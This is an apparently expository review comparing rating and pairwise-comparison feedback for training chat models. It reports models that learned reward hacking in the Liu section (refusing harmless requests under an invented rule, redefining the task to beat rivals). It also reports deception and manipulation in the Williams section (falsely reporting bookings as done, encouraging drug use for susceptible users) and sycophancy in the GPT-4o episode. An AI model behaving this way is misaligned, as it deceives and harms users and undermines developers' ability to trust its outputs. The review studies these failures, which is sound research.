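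| Best of 64, different losses | 43.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 42.0% |
| Best of 64, same loss | 45.0% | 47.3% | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| Fine-tuned chat model | 42.0% | 43.3% | 44.0% | 43.0% |

In every row, models do better when GPT-3.5 judges them in the same format as their training feedback. Using the same loss for both kinds of feedback reduces this advantage from 3.4 to 2.3 points when GPT-3.5 compares responses, and from 5.7 to 4.0 points when it scores them. Most of the advantage remains, so it probably comes from the labels.

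The same-loss test seems to be the closest anyone has come to isolating the effect of the format, because it used the same judge, answers and loss for both kinds of feedback. The two still differed in other ways, since GPT-3.5 reasoned before scoring but not before comparing. Bansal and colleagues also removed unreliable comparison labels by dropping pairs where its choice changed with the order of the answers, a filter that had no equivalent for scores. And 57% of the pairs made from scores were ties, against 47% of the direct comparisons, so the ratings-trained model had fewer training examples.

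The test is also circular because GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels and then judged the results with the same two methods. A quirk in how it scores would help the ratings-trained model in both training and evaluation. The human results are less open to this objection because people judged the answers, although GPT-3.5's labels were still used to select them.

The last row is the most relevant because it is the only one where training changed the chat model. The differences in that row were 1.3 and 1.0 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Best-of-64 selection picks an extreme answer every time, whereas a fine-tuned model only partly picks up the traits of the answers it was trained on. A difference between reward models can evidently shrink a lot by the time it reaches the user.

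### When each format favours its own product

This pattern makes it hard to tell which format trains the better model. If raters undervalue a hard-to-judge quality when they score answers separately, a reward model trained on those scores can pick a different answer from one trained on comparisons. When a developer then has new raters judge the two picks, they favour the one from the reward model trained on the format they are using. Collecting more verdicts makes both results more precise but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

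To avoid this problem, researchers can use a measure that doesn't depend on either format, such as the share of factual claims that are true, the number of warnings left out, or whether a user completed a task. Bansal and colleagues used only win rates and left the effects on helpfulness, harmfulness and invented facts to future work. Their experiment therefore shows that the selected answers differed in some way that mattered to the judges, but not whether the two kinds of training gave different weight to accuracy or length.

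### Training against a judge that scores and a judge that compares

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used full reinforcement learning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges to imitate the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI that they treated as the "gold standard". They then used the smaller judges to train chat models and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results.

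Most of the judges scored one answer at a time from 0 to 9. In a smaller follow-up, the judge compared answers, and each answer's reward was its win rate against the others sampled for the same prompt. Only some judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

With judges that didn't reason, both formats failed in the same way. The chat model kept improving according to the judge it trained against, but eventually got worse according to gpt-oss-120b. Larger scoring judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

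Models trained with judges that reasoned appeared to do very well in both formats, even when gpt-oss-120b evaluated them. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the chat models had learned to game the judge. The model trained on scores would decline a harmless request, cite an invented rule that forbade it, and then vouch for the refusal. The model trained on comparisons praised itself and tried to change what the judge took the request to be, adding requirements that its own answer met and the rival answer didn't.

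The difference is consistent with what each judge is given. An answer scored on its own only has to be acceptable, so a well-justified refusal may pass. In a comparison, the answer has to look better than another one, so making the other seem deficient can help it win. However, this explanation is based on a small number of training runs, and the behaviour might vary between runs.

Both models also did well on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a different AI judge, GPT-4.1, compares answers with those of a baseline model.

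| Type of request | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| Hard prompts | 39.1% | 86.2% |

The model trained on comparisons started as Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model than Gemini 2.5, but beat Gemini's score of 55.9% on hard prompts. The gap between the two formats can't be attributed to format alone, because the scoring judge had 4 billion parameters and the comparing judge had 8 billion. Arena-Hard also compares answers, so it may favour training by comparison, just as human comparisons did in the best-of-64 experiment. And since both models were exploiting flaws in their judges, a higher score partly means that the same exploit worked better on Arena-Hard.

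The outcome depended more on whether the judge reasoned than on whether it scored or compared answers. The chat model did not stay honest with either format. On the same hardware, training against a judge that compared answers took about six times as long as training against one that scored them, because the number of verdicts grows with the square of the number of sampled answers, so Liu and colleagues did not run larger experiments with it.

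*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of comparisons by picking one sampled answer at random as a pivot and comparing every other answer with it, in both orders. For eight answers this takes 14 comparisons, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56.

### Training on hearts

Evidence from deployed products is more informative about qualities such as warmth. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta AI, a general chatbot. Users can leave a heart on a reply, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. Han and colleagues used a million examples to train a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one.

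They then trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in the weight given to the predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They also trained all three on a helpfulness reward, based on expert annotators' pairwise choices, and on a safety reward. Users got one of the three at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
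|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with no weight | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, such as by repeatedly saying goodbye to a user typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. Average length changed by 2% or less, but Han and colleagues had designed the hearts reward to depend little on length.

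Some of this matches what evaluability theory predicts for absolute feedback. The hearts reward favoured a warm tone, which people can sense in a single reply, and poorly distinguished factual from non-factual replies. It also gave justified refusals lower scores, and filtering the training data hardly helped.

However, Han and colleagues changed how much the hearts counted, not the feedback format. The hearts and the expert choices also differed in nearly every way besides format.

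| | Hearts | Helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | Users, about their own conversations | Expert annotators following guidelines |
| **When** | Whenever users feel like it, often as a chat ends | Whenever they are assigned a pair |
| **About what** | Often companionship, recommendations and personal writing | General conversation, instructions and reasoning |
| **How often** | About 0.1% of replies get a heart | Every pair gets a verdict |
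| **What the label means** | "I love this" | "This one is more useful" |

The last row alone could explain the warmer tone. If Meta had shown users two replies and asked which one they loved more, the winners would probably have been warm too. The hearts reward may also do poorly on facts because of the kinds of conversations where people leave hearts. An encouraging reply to someone having a bad day, for example, contains few facts to get wrong.

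The drop in helpfulness also needs careful interpretation, because Han and colleagues measured it with the reward model trained on pairwise choices. They used one kind of feedback to measure the damage done by another. Fewer follow-up questions and unprompted goodbyes are more convincing evidence, since anyone can count them.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began rolling the update back on 28 April because the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

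OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this episode to a combination of changes, though people often cite it as proof that thumbs ratings teach a model to flatter. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs ratings probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

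This is an observation about one product, not an experiment. OpenAI hasn't published a version of the update without the thumbs ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they contributed. OpenAI also hasn't said how it trained the main reward signal. If it used comparisons, the episode would count in favour of pairwise feedback, but it may have used something else.

Side-by-side comparisons didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the update either. OpenAI first tested it on a small number of users, measuring thumbs, usage and side-by-side preferences, among other things. Overall, those users seemed to like the new model, but a few expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI doesn't report the side-by-side results separately, so they may have been less positive than the rest. Still, the episode suggests that who judges the answers matters at least as much as how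 many they see at once.

### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the same danger experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other language models play users who gave a thumbs up or down, and trained Llama 3 8B on these ratings with KTO, the method designed for such labels. They repeated this over several rounds so the model could learn from feedback on its latest behaviour.

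The model behaved well almost all the time at first, but it learned to do harm within a few rounds. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted that it had failed to book a ticket, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user wanted to hear that. On political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

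In the conversations about personal problems, the model learned such behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it. It targeted those users and treated the others properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change.

Williams and colleagues didn't test pairwise feedback, so their experiment can't show that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are worse than comparisons. They argue that the cause is imperfect feedback, whatever the training method, and a different method gave similar results in early tests. They expect some of the same problems with paid annotators and AI judges. But a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person as it can to a user.

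Showing users a second answer might have helped with some of these failures but not others. If one reply confirms a booking and another reports an error, the user has a reason to check, as does a rater who sees two answers give different boiling points for water on Everest. But a user who wants encouragement to take drugs would probably pick the encouraging reply.

Williams and colleagues also mixed in two safety datasets built from human comparisons, treating each winner as a thumbs up and each loser as a thumbs down. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the added data made up three quarters of the total. But the model scored better on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

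### Comparisons reward agreement and warmth too

Models can learn sycophancy from pairwise comparisons as well as from thumbs-up/down ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that, in human preference comparisons, matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. It also found that several AI assistants trained on human feedback admitted to mistakes they hadn't made when a user questioned them, and repeated users' errors. No one has measured how much sycophancy comes from each format.

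Meta's chat characters were trained mainly on comparisons, and they also became warmer, like the model trained on hearts. In both cases, Meta had asked for something close to warmth. Nie and colleagues used annotators' choices of the more engaging reply as the main reward for the characters. Over 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12 before the team reduced it. The team changed many other things between versions, so the choices may not explain all of this.

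Version 12 also shows that a model can exploit a reward learned from comparisons. In 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, the reward model rated version 12's reply above the previous version's, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. Yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% in a test with real users. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60%.

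Thumbs feedback at Meta had problems that pairwise comparison would largely avoid. The ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down varied a lot between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict thumbs well by recognising the activity without assessing the reply. It can also use signs of how happy the user was earlier in the conversation. When an annotator compares two replies to the same message, the activity and the user's earlier mood are the same for both, so neither can explain the choice. The pairwise format would have this advantage even if seeing the replies together didn't change anyone's opinion of them.

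### Length and formatting in public votes

The largest collections of side-by-side judgments come from public voting sites. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In 2024 the site's operators introduced style control, which estimates how far length and formatting sway the votes and then adjusts the ranking. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

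probability that A wins = σ(strength of A − strength of B + b × difference in style)

Here b is the attribute weight of style, which measures how much a feature such as extra length raises an answer's chance of winning. The operators found that length had a much larger effect than headings, lists or bold text. Some models, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking after the adjustment for style.

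Public voters who compare answers therefore favour longer ones. But b reflects more than bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information, so the adjustment may remove some of the credit they deserve. There are also no matching absolute ratings to compare with the votes. To find out whether comparing answers makes people give more weight to length, researchers would need to have similar visitors rate single answers from the same models, and then estimate b from those ratings.

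Style control can't correct for every way a model can win without giving better answers. Arena-Hard applies a similar adjustment to GPT-4.1's verdicts. Liu and colleagues' comparison-trained model won more than 95% of the time before this adjustment and still scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts after it, because length and formatting were only a small part of how the model gamed the judge.

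### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained two models with the same raters, answers and optimiser and varied only whether the raters saw one answer or two. Several come close to this design, and a more thorough search might find an exact match.

Wang and colleagues trained chat models on ratings and on choices from annotators who judged the same answers, and found small differences in quality and length. The annotators could see both answers whether they were rating or choosing, so the evaluation mode didn't change. Both answers were also visible in the training on willingness to pay.

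*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) compares two kinds of reward while keeping the starting model, the amount of data, the optimiser and the judge (a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B) the same. In one condition, the judge scores each answer without seeing the alternatives. In the other, the reward comes from testing evidence that compares the answers. The two conditions differ in the method of judging as well as the format, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a second answer.

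Other experiments vary only the loss. Lee and colleagues review several, and the results are mixed. Training on pairs worked better than fitting scores directly for mathematical reasoning and for ranking the quality of speech, but neither approach was consistently better for learning to play Atari games. When the pairs are constructed from existing scores, no rater has seen two answers together, so the results are little evidence about how joint and separate evaluation differ.

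A clean experiment would need at least three sets of labels from the same raters on the same answers: ratings of single answers, ratings of answers shown side by side, and side-by-side choices. Researchers would convert each set to the same number of untied pairs and train a model on each with the same loss. This would separate the effect of evaluation mode (seeing answers alone or side by side) from that of scale (rating or choosing). They would also need to train a second model on a fresh batch of labels in the same format, because two models trained on different batches will differ a little even when the format is the same.

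A new experiment would have to be larger than the 2023 one. With 553 instructions and independent verdicts, a difference in win rates must be at least about 8 points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly 4,200 instructions. Win rates would also be the wrong main outcome, since evaluation in each format tends to favour the model trained on that format. Counting factual errors, omitted warnings, words and unjustified praise in the trained models' answers would show directly which qualities each kind of feedback had encouraged.

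## Which mode of evaluation better reflects what people value?

Neither mode is better in general. Comparing answers helps people notice things that matter, such as a missing warning, but it also draws attention to differences that a user with only one answer would never notice. When the answers can be checked, researchers can compare how accurate people's judgments are in each mode. Questions of taste and value have no such test, and people may not have settled preferences for either mode to reveal.

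### Hiring one candidate at a time

The best evidence for joint evaluation comes from an experiment in which people could lose money by judging badly. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2012; journal version 2016), Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman had American college students play employees and employers. The employees did two rounds of either adding two-digit numbers or finding words in a grid of letters. They averaged about 10 correct answers in the first round of each task.

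The 554 students who played employers earned $1 for every correct answer their employee gave in the second round. In separate evaluation, each employer saw the gender and first-round score of one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10, and could hire that candidate or take someone at random from the pool. In joint evaluation, each employer saw the same information about a man and a woman, one with a 9 and the other with a 10, and could hire either of them or take someone at random.

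First-round scores predicted second-round scores, and gender did not. But many people expect men to be better at maths, and this expectation affected who got hired in the maths task.

| Candidate | Hired when seen alone | Hired when seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Man who scored 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman who scored 10 | 44% | 57% |

Across both tasks, about half of the employers who saw a below-average candidate alone hired that person, compared with 8% of those who saw two candidates. In a follow-up, Bohnet and colleagues told employers a lone candidate's second-round score, which would determine the employers' pay. The gender gap disappeared, so it probably came from beliefs about ability rather than a dislike of hiring women for maths or men for word puzzles.

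Employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two, which would lower each candidate's chances even if employers chose at random. But that can't explain a fall from 65% to 3%, or why the woman's chances rose. The evidence that comparison made employers pay more attention to scores is stronger than the evidence that it made them pay less attention to gender, because only the change for scores was statistically significant when Bohnet and colleagues tested both together. The two candidates never had equal scores, so the experiment can't show whom employers would have hired in a tie.

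Raters who can't assess the substance of an AI answer may rely on a cue such as its tone, much as employers relied on gender. The hiring result suggests that seeing a second answer would help if it gave raters better evidence of quality. If it doesn't, comparison may make them rely on the cue more. In Agrawal and Mamidi's experiment, authorship labels swayed AI judges' choices much more than the scores they gave. A judge choosing between two similar jokes may have little besides the label to go on.

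### The answer that the user never sees

The case for separate evaluation is that people usually compare options before a decision and then live with only one, as when a buyer visits ten houses and moves into one of them. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that comparing options therefore makes people overestimate how much a difference between them will matter later.

One of their experiments closely resembles rating AI answers, because people chose on behalf of others. The participants were 243 students at a Chinese university. One task was to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, and the other was to write about a success while eating a 5-gram chocolate. The choosers saw both and had to pick the one that would make another student happier, knowing that this student would never hear about the alternative. About 65% picked the failure with the larger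 chocolate, and students who chose for themselves picked it just as often.

Other students received one package without a choice and rated their happiness from −4 to +4. Those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41 overall, and those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71. The choosers had picked the package that left people less happy.

| | Choosers' prediction | Students' actual rating |
|---|---|---|
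| Writing about a success | 2.13 | 2.29 |
| Writing about a failure | −0.58 | −2.23 |
| Small chocolate | 0.47 | 1.94 |
| Large chocolate | 2.67 | 1.65 |

The choosers expected the extra chocolate to add about two points of happiness, but it added none. Someone who has only seen a 5-gram chocolate is simply pleased to have a chocolate. By contrast, recalling a failure is unpleasant even for someone who doesn't know of an alternative.

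Hsee and Zhang therefore expect distinction bias when options differ in degree, such as a larger and a smaller chocolate, but not when one is good and the other bad. They also expect little bias for qualities that people can easily judge without a comparison. When they asked students how happy various grades would make them, the answers were nearly the same in both modes.

Replication results are mixed. *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the two experiments in the 2004 paper that did not involve chocolate, with 824 people. In one, people imagined selling copies of their own book of poems. Those who compared several sales figures again exaggerated how much happier they would be with 160 sales than with 80. The other experiment, a real task with positive or negative words, did not consistently show the bias.

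A rater who compares AI answers is in much the same position as the choosers. Suppose two answers to the Everest question both give the right temperature, but one is slightly more elegant. The rater picks the elegant one, and the user who receives it doesn't know a plainer version existed. If this happens across thousands of pairs, the reward model will give elegance more weight than it has in any user's experience. Something similar may explain why the disabled readers in Smith and colleagues' study rated two sets of comments equally but more often chose the AI's set when comparing them.

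But a quality can matter to users without their noticing it. The only point of the chocolate was the pleasure of eating it, so the students' happiness was the right measure. A climber who reads a charming answer that gives 85 °C may be delighted with it and then undercook dinner. Someone who takes two medicines together can be harmed without learning that the answer left out a warning. Distinction bias is therefore a good argument for separate evaluation of tone, wit and polish, which matter mostly during reading, but not of accuracy or completeness.

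Users don't always see just one answer, either. They regenerate replies, try the same question on another chatbot, and remember last year's model. Both modes also usually collect a judgment before the user has acted on the answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that these early judgments can mislead developers when the consequences come later. For example, a travel plan may look good both alone and beside another until the traveller misses a connection.

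### How each mode can mislead

In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) considers neither mode reliable. He writes that people who judge options separately may overlook something important because they can't evaluate it, and that people who judge options together may give something too much weight just because it is easy to compare, even if it hardly affects their lives.

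Hsee's CD changers can illustrate both mistakes. People who saw one player at a time largely ignored its sound distortion, which might have mattered to them. People who saw both would pay more for the one with lower distortion, but a Conversable Economist blog post (2018) points out that most had no way of knowing whether they would hear the difference. Another blog post, Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018), makes a similar point about the two dictionaries. The one with 20,000 entries looks better beside the one with 10,000, but it is also heavier and slower to search, so the smaller one might serve most buyers better.

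Sellers can exploit either weakness. In passages that Conversable Economist quotes, Sunstein explains that if buyers will judge a product alone, the seller should display a good feature they can evaluate, such as an intact cover, next to a poor one they can't, such as a distortion rating of 0.01%. If buyers will compare the product with a rival, the seller should offer an easy comparison on something that sounds important. Marginal Revolution gives the example of a screen with 1.073 billion colours against a rival's 16.7 million, which could distract buyers from the product's shorter battery life of six hours against the rival's eight.

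Training can lead a model to similar tactics without anyone intending it. The model that Liu and colleagues trained on separate scores justified its refusals with an invented rule, which was easy to read but hard to check. The model they trained on comparisons added requirements that only its own answer met, which created a new dimension on which it could beat other answers. Both tactics fit Sunstein's account well.

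Sunstein thinks the right mode depends on the goal, such as preventing discrimination, improving consumers' lives or deterring wrongdoing. The ideal would often be what he calls global evaluation, judging with all the relevant options and facts in view, but this is rarely feasible. Showing the rater a second AI answer is only a small step in that direction, because a huge number of other answers are possible, and a different one might have drawn attention to a different quality.

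The blogger at Marginal Revolution would still take the full information and trust himself to work out what is important, though he admits this may be his own bias. His disagreement with Sunstein is about whether people can ignore an irrelevant difference once they have seen it. AI judges often fail to ignore such differences. When Tripathi and colleagues told judges to consider only formatting rules, an assertive tone still swayed their comparisons.

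### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

Arguments about which mode is more faithful assume that people already have the values being measured. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. For example, a rater may never have considered how much warmth they would give up for one extra cooking tip. Side-by-side choices and star ratings would then lead the rater to work out different answers, and there would be no true answer for either to distort.

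*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to AI training. It argues that developers mostly treat values as fixed quantities in people's heads, and that a model trained on constructed preferences picks up quirks in how the questions were asked. For instance, a health assistant might learn to say what patients find comforting when they rate it instead of what helps them over time.

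*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that rewording the question alone could shift the preferences people gave, although the effects varied between tasks. The paper presents this as useful because developers can word questions so that people's judgments better match the assumptions of the training method, which improves the fit of the reward model. But if the wording also helps create the preference, a better fit doesn't prove that the developer has learned what people already wanted.

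Instability is weaker evidence that people construct their preferences when asked. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people often gave a different verdict in the three-day retest. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people who judged the same moral scenarios repeatedly were less consistent on harder ones. Someone who works out a preference afresh each time would behave this way, but so would someone with a fixed preference who makes more mistakes on close calls.

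Some preferences seem to persist. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People differed consistently in how much length affected their ratings. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. This would be hard to explain if people invented their attitude to length each time.

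The same people's general priorities were much less informative. Those who gave high priority to a quality such as factuality didn't give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a text measure meant to capture it. But they did favour answers from models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute part of the mismatch to the measures, and don't conclude that people lack insight into their own values.

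All of these ratings came from one procedure, in which people scored up to four answers to the same prompt. They show that an attitude to length can be stable within one format, but not that it would hold in another. It's quite possible that people have lasting views on some qualities, such as length, but decide on the spot how to trade off others against each other.

### Is engagement a better standard?

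If ratings depend on how people are asked, developers could instead look at what people respond to without being asked to judge. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of engagement, then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

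When aiming for higher engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. The more popular real answers instead tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable phrasing and slightly less explicit reasoning. AI judges were also poor at predicting which real answers had received the most votes. The average correlation between their rankings and the ranking by votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18 across judges, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

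Zhang and colleagues call the models' pattern "AI preference", but it measures what models predict will be popular. It doesn't show which answers a reward model would score highly or which ones users prefer. The human part of the study is more relevant to users' preferences. A hundred annotators compared AI answers with real answers to the same questions and said which seemed more human and which they would like or endorse. The ordinary AI answers seemed less human in 93% of comparisons, yet annotators preferred them in 60%, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

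So people who compared answers side by side often chose ones written in a style that doesn't attract many votes. But nobody posted the AI answers to see how many votes they would get, so this doesn't quite show a conflict between choices and engagement. The real answers may also have included unpopular ones, which would be easier for the AI answers to beat. Annotators answered both questions on the same screen, so thinking about which answer seemed human may have affected which one they endorsed.

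One advantage of engagement over ratings is that it comes from people who chose to read the answer. But a vote is also a judgment, and the site affects how people make it. Readers typically see several answers on a page and can vote for any of them, which mixes joint evaluation with something like a thumbs up. Answers posted early or shown near the top also get more readers. Ranking answers within each question corrects for the question's popularity, but not for an answer's timing or position. Most voters also didn't ask the question, so they may vote for a funny story about a failed dinner on Everest when the person who needs to cook there wants a temperature.

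Engagement is therefore another way to elicit preferences, and it weights attributes differently. It comes close to measuring what people value when an answer is meant to entertain, but it is a bad standard for medical advice. Even when approval is sincere, training on it can go wrong, as when hearts from users taught Meta AI to say goodbye for no reason.

### When accuracy can decide

Some questions have a correct answer that doesn't depend on what raters prefer, such as the temperature at which water boils on the summit of Everest (about 70 °C). For these questions, researchers can compare the two modes without a theory of true preferences by counting how often raters favour the correct answer in each.

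Which mode works better depends on the judge and the task. In Song and colleagues' study, translators found more accuracy errors in Chinese–English translations when they compared two translations. In Jeong and colleagues' study, however, AI judges did better on trick pairs of answers when they scored each answer separately.

Comparison may also miss a fact that someone could check. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted faults into good answers. For example, they changed a database command that should have deleted only inactive accounts so that it would delete every account. Models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. The researchers selected cases where only the version written with the complaint had fixed the fault, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two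 versions.

The judge picked the repaired version 81% of the time when a small model had written both versions, but only 55% of the time when a larger model had. With complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%, respectively. The judge could declare a tie, so it didn't always prefer the faulty version when it failed to pick the repaired one. It is also less certain which answers had fixed the problem in the real conversations, because the automatic check for this agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24, where 1 is perfect).

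For the inserted faults, the automatic check agreed well with people (0.81). It used an AI judge that saw one improved answer at a time, along with the faulty original and a description of the right fix. A judge told what to look for can evidently do well without seeing a rival answer. Without that guidance, it may miss the fault even when it is also shown a correct version. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't have the judge score answers without the description, so their results can't show which mode is more accurate when the judge has to find the fault itself.

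Logic can sometimes show which mode of evaluation is better even when there is no fact to look up. In one of Sunstein's examples, inexperienced traders who saw each pack alone would pay more for ten valuable baseball cards than for the same ten plus three cheaper ones. Experienced traders made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Comparison clearly gives the better verdict here, since a buyer can throw away the three extra cards. The argument rarely applies so cleanly to AI answers. An answer with an extra correct warning contains everything the shorter one does, but it takes longer to read, and the user can't discard the warning without reading it.

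Questions of taste and value lack even that. In another of Sunstein's examples, when people considered each cause alone, they got more satisfaction from giving to protect dolphins than from giving to detect skin cancer in farm workers. When they saw both, they strongly favoured the farm workers. Many readers will feel that comparison corrected a mistake, which assumes that human health matters more. The experiment can't confirm that moral belief, and someone who thinks people undervalue animals whenever human interests are in view could say that comparison introduced the mistake.

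Showing people both of their verdicts and asking which one they stand by would replace a quick reaction with a considered one, but it isn't neutral between the modes. To reconsider both verdicts, people have to look at both options together, as they do in joint evaluation.

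## How can developers choose or combine the formats?

Developers can choose a format by working out which error would do the most damage in their task. Raters may be unable to judge a quality from one answer, or an irrelevant style may sway them. A pairwise choice doesn't show how much better the winner is, and judgments in either format may be noisy. No remedy solves all four problems. The best-tested remedy is to give an AI judge something to check answers against, such as a reference answer or a rubric. This improves both comparisons and scores, but a model can still learn to exploit whatever a rubric leaves out.

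### Analyse each answer alone, then compare

PREPAIR is meant to stop style from distracting an AI judge. The judge first analyses each answer in a separate prompt, then uses both analyses to pick a winner. Jeong and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 analysed the list of nine AI uses separately, it identified that the instruction had asked for only one example, which it had missed in the direct comparison.

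The table shows how many percentage points PREPAIR gained or lost against plain comparison and plain scoring.

| Judge | Trick pairs: against comparing | Trick pairs: against scoring | MT-Bench: against comparing | MT-Bench: against scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +18.2 | +1.9 | +0.7 | +9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | +10.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 | +2.4 |
| GPT-4 | +3.1 | −1.9 | −2.6 | +10.7 |
| GPT-4o | +0.3 | −1.6 | +0.1 | +17.2 |

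On trick pairs, PREPAIR reduced the bias that comparison causes in the weaker judges, but plain scoring did at least as well with three of the four. Plain scoring also did slightly better with Prometheus 2 7B, a small model built for judging (48.9% to 48.6%). On ordinary pairs, PREPAIR did much better than scoring, partly because whole-number scores produce many ties.

Jeong and colleagues also had judges write the two analyses in a single prompt with both answers in view. GPT-3.5 got 37.6% of the trick pairs right this way, compared with 54.2% when it wrote the analyses separately, so the benefit came from isolating the answers, not from the extra writing. GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way.

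An independent test had similar results. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested PREPAIR on 11 open-weight judges. Average accuracy rose from 61.7% to 71.5% on trick pairs and fell from 74.6% to 72.6% on MT-Bench. Here PREPAIR beat plain scoring, whose accuracy was 65.0% on the trick pairs and 68.4% on MT-Bench. With GPT-4o as the judge, PREPAIR lowered average accuracy across five datasets from 86.9% to 85.9%.

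The method requires one extra call per answer, and a developer can reuse each analysis in every comparison involving that answer. Comparing all pairs of eight answers therefore takes 36 calls instead of 28. Neither group trained a model on PREPAIR's verdicts, and all the judges date from 2024 or earlier. A current judge that reasons at length may already do some of this analysis unprompted.

### Give the judge a reference answer

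A reference answer can help with both low evaluability and distraction. It gives a judge scoring a single answer something to compare it with, and reminds a judge choosing between two answers what the task was.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write the references for the 11 weaker judges. They told the judges to check facts against the reference and to mark down content that went beyond it. In the scoring format, each judge rated one answer at a time from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score won.

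| | Comparing: without reference | Comparing: with reference | Scoring: without reference | Scoring: with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick pairs | 61.7% | 74.9% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| MT-Bench | 74.6% | 76.7% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Average of five datasets | 72.3% | 79.1% | 67.8% | 73.6% |

The reference helped comparison about twice as much as scoring on trick pairs, but helped scoring about twice as much as comparison on MT-Bench. We would expect this if the main weakness of comparison is distraction and that of scoring is low evaluability. Results on the other three datasets were mixed, with scoring gaining more on two and comparison gaining more on the third.

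Some of the gain in the table comes from better instructions. A reworded prompt with no reference averaged 73.7% on comparisons. Adding a reference to a standard prompt, with little guidance on how to use it, raised the average only to 74.0%.

References also reduced noise a little, raising agreement between any two judges from 76.6% to 81.4% of comparisons. Having each judge repeat the comparison with references from different models, then taking a majority vote, added only 0.7 points on the four datasets where Shi and colleagues tried it. Strong judges gained less from references, with GPT-4o's average rising from 86.9% to 87.6% when it used ones it had written. On trick pairs, references that people had corrected did 1.6 to 1.9 points better than uncorrected ones with all four judges tested.

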